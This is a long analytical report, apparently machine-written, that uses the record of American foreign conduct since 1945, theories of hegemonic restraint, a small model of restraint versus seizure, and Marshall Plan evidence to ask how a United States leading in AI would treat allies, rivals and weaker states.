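# American Conduct Toward Other Nations Since 1945 as Evidence for How an AI-Dominant United States Would Behave

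## The question and the record in outline

Since 1945 the United States has been the strongest state in the world, with the Soviet Union as a rival until about 1991 and then with no equal for two decades or more. It has helped rebuild Western Europe and promised to defend it, worked to overthrow several foreign governments, and invaded countries that had not attacked it. People cite this history, usually without much detail, when they argue about which country should lead in developing the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of them want the United States to lead, partly because a hostile power might otherwise get there first. They also assume that the United States, once ahead, would treat other countries acceptably, and this report tests that assumption.

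Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for American leadership in his essay Situational Awareness (2024). He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give whoever led in it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States should use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. He proposed that once victory was clear, Washington would offer China and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits if they joined a nonproliferation regime.

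In his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, Robert Wright granted for the sake of argument that a Chinese lead in AI would be worrying, but asked why an American lead should not be worrying too, given a series of American attacks on other countries that in his view broke the UN Charter. He did not conclude that China would be the safer winner. He wants the two governments to negotiate.

How the United States would behave determines how far other countries can rely on Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference. A country that has already lost the race has few means of enforcing that promise, so it has to judge the promise mainly by the winner's habits. American conduct alone does not settle who should lead, because someone could expect bad behaviour from Washington and still prefer it to Beijing if they expected worse there.

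### The main terms

A state has hegemony when it has enough power to set and enforce the main rules among states, by consent, coercion or both. Unipolarity means that there is only one great power, and bipolarity means that there are two, as in the Cold War.

Some scholars use "hegemony" more strictly. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro reserves the word for a state that can control the external behaviour of all the others. He notes that in a unipolar world other states still have significant freedom of action, because no great power can exert control everywhere at once. His theory of unipolarity would stop applying if the leading state became a hegemon in this sense. By this standard the United States has never been a hegemon. If AI made it one, none of its past conduct would have taken place in the same situation.

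The liberal order is the American-led system of alliances, open trade and international institutions that the United States and its partners built after 1945. In *The end of liberal international order?*, a sympathetic account, Ikenberry (2018) lists its organising ideas as economic openness, multilateral institutions, security cooperation and democratic solidarity. He stresses that its founders built it inside one half of the Cold War world, as part of the struggle against Soviet communism, and that it spread outwards only when the Soviet Union collapsed.

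The German Marshall Fund's *What is the Liberal International Order?* argues that imprecision about the phrase's meaning hides tensions within the concept. One such tension appears in Patrick Porter's definition, in a sceptical 2018 Cato Institute paper, where "liberal" covers both the spread of free markets and democratic constitutions and the rule of law through international institutions. A government that invades a dictatorship without UN approval to install a democracy pursues the first of these aims by violating the second.

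Transformative AI is AI that changes economic and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where it means AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI-dominant United States is one whose lead in such AI gives it far more economic or military power than any other state.

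A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger condition, requiring a lead large enough to secure one's preferred outcome against all opposition and to keep that position. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* sets the threshold at complete world domination, and adds that this may require much more than the ability to destroy, since the leader may also have to be safe from future attacks. Transformative AI would not necessarily give a country this advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep rough military parity. It argues that a decisive military advantage would require a very rapid or discontinuous leap that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. "AI-dominant" therefore covers a range of leads, and a prediction about a United States with a modest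 lead may not hold for one with a decisive strategic advantage.

### A short chronology

Two sources cover much of the record. The Council on Foreign Relations' *All Foreign Decisions* (2026) ranks the 25 best and 25 worst foreign policy decisions in American history, based on votes by over 330 historians. The State Department's *A Short History of the Department of State* recounts the early Cold War event by event.

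From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. But Monteiro declines to call these years unipolar, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

- 1945: The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan surrenders.
- 1945: The United States and its wartime partners found the United Nations.
- 1947: President Truman asks for aid to Greece and Turkey against communist expansion.
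- 1948: Congress passes the Marshall Plan for the recovery of Western Europe.
- 1948–49: American and British aircraft supply West Berlin through a Soviet blockade.
- 1949: The United States, Canada and ten European states form the NATO alliance.

The Cold War then ran to 1989, with two great powers and a long series of contests in third countries.

- 1950–53: American-led forces defend South Korea and cross into the North.
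- 1951: The United States signs a security treaty with Australia and New Zealand.
- 1953: Washington supports the overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh.
- 1954: Washington supports the overthrow of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz.
- 1961: Cuban exiles with American backing land at the Bay of Pigs and fail.
- 1962: Washington and Moscow step back from war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.
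- 1965: American combat forces deploy to Vietnam.
- 1968: The United States signs the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.
- 1970: American troops enter Cambodia, which American aircraft had been bombing in secret.
- 1971–72: President Nixon opens relations with communist China.
- 1972: Washington and Moscow agree to limit their missiles and missile defences.
- 1973: Chilean officers overthrow President Salvador Allende, whom Washington had worked to undermine.
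- 1983: American forces invade Grenada.
- 1986: Congress overrides a presidential veto to impose sanctions on apartheid South Africa.
- 1989: American forces invade Panama.

From 1991 to the mid-2010s the United States had no peer.

- 1990–91: Germany reunites with American support, and the Soviet Union collapses.
- 1991: An American-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait.
- 1995: The World Trade Organization begins work.
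- 1999: NATO admits Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.
- 1999: NATO bombs Serbia over Kosovo without approval from the UN Security Council.
- 2001: The United States invades Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11.
- 2003: The United States invades Iraq.
- 2011: The United States and its allies intervene in Libya under a UN mandate, and the government falls.

China has since become a serious competitor. Ikenberry also dates a break on the American side to 2016, when Americans elected the first president since the 1930s who was actively hostile to liberal internationalism.

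- 2017: President Trump announces that the United States will leave the Paris climate agreement.
- 2020: An American air strike in Iraq kills Iran's top military commander.
- 2022: The United States arms Ukraine after Russia invades it.
- 2022: Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China.
- June 2025: The United States attacks Iran from the air.
- January 2026: American forces attack Venezuela.
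- February 2026: The *New York Times* reports that Cuba is near collapse under an American blockade.

A chronology of this sort has a built-in bias because it lists only what governments did. It omits the governments that Washington disliked but left alone, and the wars that it considered but did not fight. Readers need those cases as well to judge how often the United States intervenes when it could.

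### Five kinds of conduct

Motives are hard to observe, and officials have every reason to describe their own generously. Five kinds of conduct are easier to see.

The first part of the record is the use of force, which ranges from a single air strike to a long occupation. Its legality matters as well as its frequency. Wright leaves the 1995 bombing of Bosnia off his list because the Security Council had authorised it, but he includes the bombing of Serbia.

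Interference in other governments is usually less visible than war. It includes covert regime change, in which a state secretly tries to replace a foreign government while keeping its own role deniable, and electoral intervention, in which a state tries, openly or secretly, to help one side in another state's election. Economic coercion covers sanctions, blockades and the denial of technology, and it can harm as many people as a war.

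The remaining two can count in the country's favour. One is the sharing of gains, and the standard example is the Marshall Plan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Marshall Plan*, the United States gave sixteen European countries $13.2 billion in grants and loans from 1948 to 1951, or roughly $180 billion in today's money.

The other is acceptance of rules that bind the United States itself. This is a more demanding test than support for rules in general, because a strong state loses little by writing rules for others. In 1972 Washington accepted limits on its own missiles. The Nonproliferation Treaty is a more awkward case because it bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the United States and four other states keep theirs under a looser duty to negotiate disarmament. Situational Awareness takes the nuclear nonproliferation regime as its model for AI.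 Such a regime could be valuable, but other countries might learn very little from it about whether Washington would restrain itself. The failure to look for here is unilateralism, which means acting without or against the agreement of allies and international institutions.

### Allies, rivals and weaker states

A single verdict on American conduct would hide how much it has varied with the country it affected. Excluding the two atomic bombings and everything before 1945, ten of the fifteen decisions that historians ranked among the best concern European allies or dealings with the Soviet Union and China. Twelve of the fourteen decisions ranked among the worst concern action in or against a much weaker country, such as Iran, Guatemala, Cuba, Vietnam, Cambodia, Chile or Iraq. This is only a hint, because the historians chose from a fixed list of decisions, but it is reason enough to consider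 three groups of countries separately.

Allies are the states that the United States has bound itself to defend. The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026) counts a country or area as an ally only if a written agreement, usually a treaty, clearly obliges the United States to fight for it. Agreements on military bases or arms sales do not qualify, and neither does friendship. Brookings' *Who are America's allies and are they paying their fair share* notes that Israel and Saudi Arabia are close partners but not formal allies.

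Rivals are states that oppose the United States and are strong enough to deter it or compete with it. The Soviet Union was the main rival until 1991, and China and Russia are the main ones now. Cuba and Iran have been hostile to the United States for decades, but they belong in the third group, the weaker non-allied states, because neither has been able to deter an American attack as the Soviet Union could. The third group includes most of the world's countries.

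Sorting states by strength alone would hide a difference that matters in a study of conduct, which is whether a state has an American defence commitment. Monteiro sorts by strength for his own purposes, separating "major powers", which can deter even the strongest state, from "minor powers", which cannot. This puts Japan in the same class as the Pacific island of Niue, although Japan has an American defence commitment and most weak states do not.

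Latin American states are hard to classify. The Rio Treaty of 1947 is a mutual defence pact for the Americas, and under the Stimson Center's test its members are American allies. Chile was a member in 1973. Defense One (2017) counts the pact as still active, though it has lost signatories while NATO has gained them. Excluding Chile from the allied group because of how Washington treated it would be circular, since the United States would then treat allies well by definition. A better criterion is independent of treatment. From here on, "allies" means states alongside which the United States seriously plans to fight a rival power, such as the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Most Rio Treaty states therefore count as weaker non-allied states. Under the formal test they would count as allies, and the American record toward allies would look worse.

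### Judging the record and predicting from it

The historians' survey addressed whether the United States acted well, not what it would do next. According to the Council's description of its method in *Historians Rank the 10 Best and 10 Worst U.S. Foreign Policy Decisions*, respondents chose from 120 decisions those that did most to advance, or to harm, American "national interests and values". A Guatemalan historian might ask a different question. Even a perfect ranking would not show which conditions produced the good decisions, or whether those conditions will return.

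The Marshall Plan shows how much judging American conduct morally can differ from using it to forecast. William Clayton, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was frank about the plan's economic motive: "We need markets—big markets—in which to buy and sell." The Truman administration also wanted to keep communist parties out of power in Western Europe. Someone judging the plan morally might give less credit for aid with such motives, or might think that what matters is the good it did for Europeans. Either way, the motives are useful to a forecaster. They suggest that Washington shares gains when it needs customers and partners against a rival, but leave open what it would do if it needed them less.

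A state's conduct under present constraints may be a poor guide to its conduct once its power has grown greatly, and its aims can change with its leaders or with the power itself. No single kind of evidence solves this problem, and each has gaps. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Instances of Use of United States Armed Forces Abroad, 1798-2023* (2023) lists hundreds of cases without regard to their size, so a brief landing and a major war each count as one entry. Using the 2019 edition, Aftergood (2019) reports in *Use of US Armed Forces Abroad, 1798-2019* that there have been only nineteen years since 1798 without American forces in operations abroad. He also notes that the list leaves out covert action, so a reader who relied on it would miss the American part in the Iranian coup of 1953.

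| Kind of evidence | What it can contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reasons why a dominant state might or might not restrain itself | Whether those reasons survive a much larger lead |
| Economic measurement | The size of the gains from American leadership, and who received them | Whether Washington would share with partners it no longer needed |
| Declassified files | What officials knew, wanted and ordered in a particular case | How typical the case was |
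| Counts of interventions | How often the United States intervened, and when | Motive and scale, and any case the compilers missed |
| Earlier technology leads | Conduct while the United States had something that others lacked | Whether a few narrow leads resemble a lead in AI |
| Comparison across periods | Whether conduct changed once the Soviet rival had gone | Which of many simultaneous changes was the cause |
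| Present conduct | How current leaders behave while ahead in AI | How their successors would behave |
| Foreign opinion | How people on the receiving end see American power | Whether their expectations are accurate |

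## Theories of what restrains a dominant state

The United States has acted since 1945 under constraints that a large lead in AI might remove. Scholars of international relations have argued for about half a century over which constraints on a dominant state matter. Some think that it restrains itself because it would lose more than it gained by dominating others, and others think that it does so only when somebody can hurt it. A much bigger American lead might change rather little if the first view is right, but it would be bad for everyone else if only the fear of other states restrains Washington.

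### Ikenberry's institutional bargain

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry considers a country that has just won a major war and is far stronger than any other. It can dominate the others, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to use its advantage to build an order they will accept. He argues that winners have had reason to try for an accepted order, because domination needs constant enforcement and their advantage shrinks as other countries recover, while rules they set when they are strongest can benefit them for decades.

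The other states have to agree, though, and they have reason to fear that the winner will exploit or abandon them. Its promises alone will not reassure them, so it joins alliances that commit it to consult and to fight, and it accepts trade rules that apply to itself. These commitments make going back on its promises slow, public and damaging. In exchange, the weaker states cooperate willingly and do not form a coalition against it. Ikenberry calls the winner's side of this exchange strategic restraint, meaning a strong state's choice to limit its own use of power so that others accept its lead.

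Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's book, quotes its central formula, that stable political orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". Under a domestic constitution, for example, a party that wins an election gets to govern but cannot use the victory to stop the losers from ever winning, so the losers can accept the result. Ikenberry thinks institutions can partly restrain power in this way among states, particularly when the strongest state has an open political system.

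Ikenberry's *After Victory* credits American openness and shared institutions with stable relations among the industrial democracies, so its claim is mostly about allies. His *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) describes the wider system as a hierarchy with liberal features, in which the United States provided security and open markets and enjoyed special rights in return. That system also included client states, and the logic of the bargain gives no reason to expect them to get the same terms as allies. A country whose cooperation Washington hardly needs has little to offer in exchange for restraint. According to *A World of Our Making*, in Democracy Journal, the United States took charge of the liberal project and then found itself running an international order. Because Washington did not plan the whole arrangement, it might not make the same bargain again.

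The survival of the alliances is evidence for the theory. Many realists expected them to lose influence once the Soviet threat was gone. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998/99), Ikenberry pointed out that this had not happened and argued that these realists had overlooked how far institutions bind their members.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised *After Victory* but doubted that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon's power. The doubt is natural because a state strong enough to design the institutions is probably strong enough to ignore them. If it obeys them only when obedience suits it, something other than the institutions is restraining it.

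The George W. Bush administration soon tested Ikenberry's theory, above all by invading Iraq, and he acknowledged the difficulty. The strong version of his claim, he wrote, was that the United States had bound itself so tightly that it could not break free. The weaker version was that a president could try to break free but would not want to, and would suffer for it if he did. He answered that the administration may well have suffered for trying, and that it retreated from its policies in its last years. He also identified unipolarity itself as one of the deeper causes of the administration's conduct.

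This nearly abandons the strong version. The weaker one depends on other states being able to punish Washington, for instance by withholding troops, bases, votes or trade, all of which would presumably matter less to a United States with a much larger lead. Monteiro adds that the institutions date from the start of the Cold War. The Soviet Union also existed for most of their history, so it is hard to know how much of the restraint to credit to them.

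### Hegemonic stability theory

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, worried about the opposite problem, a strong state that does too little. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. He thought stability required a country willing to keep its market open to other countries' goods and lend in a panic, and no country filled that role.

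Economists call this kind of stability a public good because it is hard to exclude anyone from it, so everyone would rather someone else paid. Suppose it costs 30 to maintain and is worth 100 to the world. A country that receives 40 of the 100 gains even if it pays the full cost, while a country that receives 10 would lose by doing so. By this reasoning, a very large state will maintain the system out of self-interest and tolerate free riders.

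In Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the dominant state also provides order, but to protect its own security, economic and ideological interests. Gilpin agreed that public goods give other states "an interest in following" the leader (quoted in Layne, *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, 2006). In the coercive version of the theory, the leader also makes other states contribute, so they gain on balance only if the order is worth more to them than what the leader takes.

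Duncan Snidal's *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) draws this distinction between benevolent and coercive leadership and argues that the theory's optimistic conclusions hold only under special conditions. Many of the goods a leader provides are not really public, because it can shut a country out of its market or alliance and demand something in return for admission. Snidal also argued that a few mid-sized states can sometimes maintain an order together, in which case the world needs a single leader less than Kindleberger supposed.

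Kindleberger had already addressed the worry about exploitation in a 1981 article. He accepted that a leader might abuse its position, but he thought too little leadership and too many free riders were a greater danger to the world economy. That was a reasonable view for someone who studied the 1930s. It is less reassuring when the leader's advantage is growing fast, because a bigger lead increases both its stake in a stable world and what it can demand from other countries. Advanced technology is also a good that a supplier can withhold from others.

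### The realist case that unbalanced power leads to abuse

Realists hold that states must look after their own security because there is no government above them, and they doubt that a strong state's interests will restrain it for long. Kenneth Waltz's version of the argument applies even to a well-meaning state, because a country that faces no serious threat can survive mistakes and indulgences that would ruin a weaker one. In a passage from 2000 that Monteiro quotes, Waltz wrote that the absence of serious threats gives the United States "wide latitude in making foreign policy choices". Other states worry even while the strong state behaves well, since it may behave differently later, so they arm themselves or join forces against it. Once they have restored a balance, the strong state has to be careful again.

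John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states seek power in order to survive. Because no state can be sure what the others intend, the safest position is to be much stronger than all of them, and a great power will take opportunities to become so when the likely losses are tolerable. He thinks the oceans stop any state from dominating much beyond its own region. Layne disagrees, arguing that the United States has sought a dominant position since the early 1940s and has kept forces permanently in Western Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf to prevent new great powers from emerging there. In his view, even a state that only wants to stay dominant has to keep expanding, because it must keep suppressing potential rivals.

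In a roundtable on Monteiro's later book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), Layne argued that a state without a peer is easily lured into military adventures, which he called the "unipole's temptation." He added that such a state will fight small countries partly to impress larger ones.

The realists Waltz and Layne both predicted in the early 1990s that new great powers would soon rise to balance against the United States, but this balancing did not happen. Layne conceded in 2006 that these predictions "were wrong" and gave three reasons: second-rank powers had felt pressure to side with the United States as well as against it; Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had domestic problems; and it is harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than against one that is still rising. He maintained that the underlying argument was sound, that China's rise might yet confirm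 it, and that some states were resisting in less open ways. Some American allies, for example, were building up their forces so that they could act independently, which he calls leash-slipping.

A theory that predicts an eventual balance of power without giving a date is difficult to refute. Waltz and Layne expected the United States to misuse unbalanced power and other states to stop it. Other states did not, which weakens realism's prediction of restraint more than its prediction of misuse. William Wohlforth, whom Layne quotes, argues that beyond a certain concentration of power, counterbalancing becomes too burdensome to attempt. If so, other governments' quiet acceptance of American primacy does not show that they trusted Washington, because they may have had no workable alternative.

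Monteiro raised a different objection to Layne's argument in the roundtable with Wohlforth and colleagues. He argued that if a dominant state's nature causes wars and never changes, it does not explain why wars are more frequent at some times than at others. He added that fighting is expensive, so even a very powerful state would rather win concessions. A stronger United States might therefore fight fewer wars because weaker countries give way to its threats sooner, and anyone counting wars in the historical record would mistake that for restraint.

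### Monteiro's route to war with weaker states

Monteiro reaches a pessimistic conclusion about weaker states without assuming that the dominant state wants more than it already has. During the Cold War, a small country at odds with one superpower could look to the other for help, so attacking it risked a much larger war. When there is only one great power, a weak state at odds with it has no other power to protect it, cannot deter it and cannot be sure of its intentions. Monteiro calls this position extreme self-help. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, described the same position after the Gulf War of 1991 when he said, "We don't have a patron anymore."

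Most weak states go along with the dominant power. Some refuse, often because it has sided with a neighbour they are in dispute with, so they gain little from the existing order. These states try to arm themselves, and the best protection they could acquire is a nuclear weapon. The dominant state has strong reasons to prevent this, since a nuclear weapon would make a hostile government almost immune to coercion and might start a regional arms race. So it demands that the weak state stop. The weak state has a reason to refuse even though it would probably lose a war, because giving in would certainly mean going without the weapon. This makes preventive war likely. War can also start when a weak state makes a small grab to test what the dominant power will tolerate, and misjudges the limit.

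All of this can happen under what Monteiro calls defensive dominance, where the leading state wants only to keep borders, alignments and the distribution of power as they are. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change them in its own favour, and weak states have more to fear. The leading state can escape such wars by disengaging, but it would have to withdraw completely from every region other than its own, which would leave other states freer to fight each other.

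Monteiro (2013), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, chooses among these strategies by weighing the losses from war against the benefits of being the dominant power. The United States loses relatively little in wars against weak states and gains a good deal from its position. He therefore thinks its best course is to defend the military status quo while letting other powers grow richer, and he accepts that this will mean frequent small wars. He also argues that, paradoxically, unparalleled power "requires unequalled self-restraint", and he recommends forbearance toward rising powers with nuclear weapons. If Washington tries to hold back their economies, they will have more reason to build forces to match its own.

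Michael Beckley raised the most serious objection in the roundtable with Wohlforth and colleagues. He argued that weak states want nuclear weapons whether there is one great power or several, and that every country that has sought them began before 1991. Both superpowers also clashed regularly with weak states during the Cold War. A sole great power is better able to attack such states but has less interest in doing so, because no rival is waiting to win them over.

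Monteiro replied that the lack of a protector makes an old problem worse, because the weak state has more to gain from a nuclear weapon and the strong one expects to lose less in a war. Most of the likely candidates, such as Iran and North Korea, already had nuclear programmes by 1991, which would explain why nobody started a new one. He did not claim that a world with one great power has more wars than other worlds, since wars are too rare to test this properly. His theory therefore explains fairly well how such wars start, but it is a rather weak basis for forecasting how many there will be.

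Wohlforth (2012) argued that by almost any worldwide measure of war, including a person's chance of dying in organised violence, the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful on record. He thinks unipolarity permitted the American interventions of that period but did not dictate them, which leaves room for Washington to learn from its failures. However, the wars a dominant state fights itself are a better measure of its behaviour than the worldwide level of violence. Wohlforth's example of learning is that after Korea and Vietnam, Washington turned from direct intervention to proxy wars and covert operations. This change made American soldiers safer, but the United States may still have shown little restraint toward the countries it targeted.

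Neither writer's argument covers the most extreme case, in which a leading state could destroy every other country's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. Such a state might become a hegemon in Monteiro's strict sense, though he thought this unlikely. China and Russia would then lose the protection from invasion that their nuclear weapons now give them and that Iraq lacked in 2003.

### A small model of restraint

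A simple illustrative model helps show where the theories disagree. In it, a dominant state chooses once between restraint and seizure. If it chooses restraint, it receives v every year, the value of other states' willing cooperation. If it seizes what it wants, it gains G once, immediately, and from next year it receives w every year, the value of ruling by coercion minus the resources it uses to overcome resistance. Other states never cooperate willingly again. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the state cares about next year compared with this one.

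A yearly stream of v that starts now is worth v/(1 − d), and a yearly stream of w that starts next year is worth d·w/(1 − d). Restraint therefore pays as long as

v/(1 − d) ≥ G + d·w/(1 − d),

which is the same as requiring G to be no more than (v − d·w)/(1 − d).

Ikenberry thinks a dominant state gains a lot from cooperating with other states, and that institutions keep those gains large. In Kindleberger's theory, the leading state's gains come from an open world economy. Realists look mainly at what a dominant state could gain by coercion, and expect this to stay small only while other states can resist.

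If v = 10, w = 4 and d = 0.9, restraint is worth 100 and coercive rule is worth 36, so restraint is worthwhile while G is at most 64. If a technology lead then makes resistance much easier to overcome and w rises to 9, coercive rule is worth 81, and restraint is worthwhile only while G is at most 19. The limit on G has fallen by over two thirds, even though the state is as patient as before and still gets more each year from willing partners than from unwilling ones. If w rises above about 11.1, restraint is not worthwhile even when there is nothing to seize.

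The example quantifies the power shift problem, which is the difficulty of judging a much stronger state by its past conduct. A change of leader can have a similar effect even if power stays the same. If w is again 4, a government that values next year half as much as this year (d = 0.5) will restrain itself only while G is at most 16.

Technology could also encourage restraint. States have often seized land, oil or markets because they wanted more than they had at home. If w stays at 9 and seizure would bring in 40, the state seizes, because 40 is above the limit of 19. If cheap energy and automated production at home then shrink the prize to 10, restraint is again the better choice, although the state is as capable of coercion as before. But a country that can make everything it needs may also have less use for partners. If v falls from 10 to 9, the limit falls to 9, and the state again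 does better by seizing a prize of 10.

The same arithmetic can lead one government to treat different countries very differently. For an ally with a large economy and useful bases, v is high. For a poor country outside the alliances, v might be 3 and w might be 2. With d = 0.9, restraint toward that country is the better choice only while G is at most 12, compared with 64 for the ally. For a rival with nuclear weapons, G is enormously negative because an attempt at seizure could bring retaliation. Restraint is then the better choice whatever v and w are, but it would depend entirely on the rival's ability to retaliate.

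The model leaves out fear. Governments often attack because they are afraid rather than because they want a prize, and their fears can be mistaken. The model also treats the United States as a single calculating actor, with no Congress, courts or voters, and no moral objection to seizing things.

### What each theory predicts as the gap widens

Not all of these writers discussed all three groups of countries, so some of the entries below extend their reasoning.

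| Theory | Allies | Rivals | Weaker non-allied states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikenberry's bargain | Restraint lasts while Washington values willing partners, but allies become less able to punish lapses | Good terms for those who join the institutions, little protection for those who stay out | Restraint only where shared institutions include them |
| Hegemonic stability, benevolent | More public goods, and more tolerance of free riding | Some benefit from a stable world economy | Some benefit from a stable world economy |
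| Hegemonic stability, coercive | Higher charges for protection and market access | Exclusion from markets and technology | Higher charges, with the least power to bargain |
| Waltz, Layne and Mearsheimer | Less independence, and some attempts to regain it | Efforts to keep them down, and an arms competition if they can afford one | More intervention as resistance weakens |
| Monteiro | Continued protection unless Washington disengages | No war while nuclear deterrence holds, and less arming if Washington accepts their growth | Deference from most, recurrent wars with those that resist |

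More theory is unlikely to settle these disagreements. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, warn that the number of great powers explains at best part of how states behave. A sole great power could rule by force or by consent. The United States is also the only such state in modern times, so it is nearly impossible to separate what dominant states do from what the United States does.

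The other large gap in Monteiro's theory is domestic politics. Jeffrey Taliaferro, in the roundtable with Wohlforth and colleagues, objected that the theory could not explain why the Bush administration attacked Iraq, which was in deep decline, rather than Iran, which was gaining strength. Monteiro was content to leave such matters to others, which is reasonable for a theorist who wants a simple theory, but a forecaster has to account for them because American aims can change with each president.

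The model's quantities include how much the United States gains from willing partners and how easily it can coerce unwilling ones. These are empirical questions, and economists have at least tried to measure the gains.

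## Economic and institutional evidence for the liberal order

The argument for American leadership rests heavily on what other countries gained from it after 1945. The strength of that argument depends on how large those gains were, who received them, and how much control Washington took in return.

### The terms of Marshall aid

The Marshall Plan cost the United States the equivalent of around 5% of its 1948 GDP over four years, according to UCLA Economics' *Infrastructure, Development and the Marshall Plan*. The aid averaged 2.5% of the recipients' combined national income while it lasted, Eichengreen and Uzan calculate in *The Marshall Plan* (1992), but Austria received nearly 6% and Sweden less than 0.5%. Grants made up more than 90% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018).

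Washington attached conditions to Marshall Plan aid. Before it accepted the Europeans' joint programme, the State Department made them promise to meet production targets, stabilise their currencies, reduce trade barriers, look for dollars elsewhere, take joint responsibility for the results and set up a permanent organisation to coordinate the work. Washington's strongest means of control was the counterpart fund. For every dollar of aid, the recipient government had to set aside the same value in its own currency. It could spend that money only on purposes the Americans approved, so each dollar of aid gave Washington a say over two dollars' worth of resources.

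This changed policy more in some countries than in others. The amounts in the table below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the accounts of each country's experience come from Eichengreen and Uzan.

| Country | Aid, 1948–52 ($ million) | How far the conditions changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | Little influence over budgets, because Britain used nearly all its counterpart money to pay off debt |
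| France | 2,714 | New taxes and limits on central bank lending, but France never fully met an American target |
| Italy | 1,509 | Washington delayed the release of funds, and Italy changed its economic policy |
| Greece | 707 | The government needed American consent for any important economic or military decision |

France missed its targets quarter after quarter, but Washington never suspended its counterpart funds. French politicians warned that harsher budgets would bring down the government and help the Communists, and the Americans eased their demands. Greece had no such bargaining power. European governments also had two clauses removed from the draft agreements, one of which would have given the United States first claim on their strategic materials.

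Even among friendly countries in a single programme, Washington took more control where it could. Large economies whose recovery it needed got better terms than Greece, a small economy that could not manage without the money. If a lead in AI made the United States less dependent on its partners, more of them might be in Greece's position.

### What the aid achieved

Industrial production in the countries that took part in the Marshall Plan rose by 55% between 1947 and 1951. The aid does not account for all of this growth. Europe's industrial output had already grown by 15% from 1946 to 1947, before the aid began, and it grew at about the same rate in the next two years. West Germany grew fastest, though its share of the aid was not especially large.

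Eichengreen and Uzan looked first at the obvious ways aid might have helped, by paying for investment, imports and public spending. They estimated how each varied with Marshall aid across countries, then simulated growth without the aid. Through these three channels, the aid raised output by less than 0.1% on average in the two years when it should have mattered most.

Estimates based on shortages of raw materials give a somewhat larger figure. J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen used a 1950 table of purchases between Italian industries to calculate that losing all the coal financed by the Marshall Plan would have reduced Italian output by 3.2%. This is probably too high, since firms would have found ways to use less coal and the government would have spent its remaining dollars differently. The encyclopedia article *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* summarises work by Borchardt and Buchheim,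 who rated the imports more highly and argued that they sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing.

When Eichengreen and Uzan allowed aid to affect growth in other ways, the estimates became much larger. Austria, which received aid worth 7% of its national product in 1948, grew by an extra 7 percentage points over the following year. They explain this by what they call a marketing crisis. Governments held prices down while printing money, so farmers fed grain to their animals instead of selling it for currency they did not trust, and firms hoarded stock. Ending the crisis meant freeing prices and balancing budgets, and every political faction wanted another to bear the cost. If, for example, the factions' claims add up to 105% of national income, aid worth 2.5% halves the sacrifice they have to share, which makes a settlement easier to reach.

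This explanation is plausible, but the regressions do not test it directly. They show that countries with more aid grew faster for reasons other than investment, imports and public spending. The paper then argues from food prices and inventories that the reason was the end of hoarding. The political history also supports the explanation less well than the paper suggests. The Communists left the French and Italian governments in May 1947, a few weeks before Marshall's speech, so his offer cannot have caused their departure, although it may have helped the new coalitions survive.

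De Long and Eichengreen's *History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion about the aid as a whole. They think it was too small to have sped up recovery much by financing investment, and that it mattered because its conditions pushed governments toward markets and financial stability. On this view, the benefit came partly from American interference. Eichengreen and Uzan found that aid worth 2% of national product raised output by 4.6% the next year if the country was allowed to spend the matching counterpart funds on production, and by only 0.3% if it was not. Countries with good projects may have been the most likely to get approval, in which case the gap overstates the effect of approval. Even so, the aid's effect seems to have depended a good deal on American officials' decisions.

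The gains may not have lasted. Using quarterly data for ten countries from 1948 to 1955, Eichengreen and Uzan found that aid first raised industrial production and then lowered it by about as much, so recovery came sooner but production ended up at about the same level. They add that their method would miss slower changes, such as unions and employers learning to accept lower wages and profits now in return for investment.

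Later studies of Italy compare places and firms within one country, which avoids many of the problems of comparing Austria with Sweden. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) uses differences in the value of reconstruction grants across Italian provinces. Provinces that could modernise their infrastructure faster had larger increases in farm output, especially of perishable crops, as one would expect if better roads and railways got food to market before it spoiled. Farmers there also bought more labour-saving machines, and more industrial firms opened. However, a comparison between provinces cannot show the effect on Italy as a whole, because some of those firms might otherwise have opened in other provinces.

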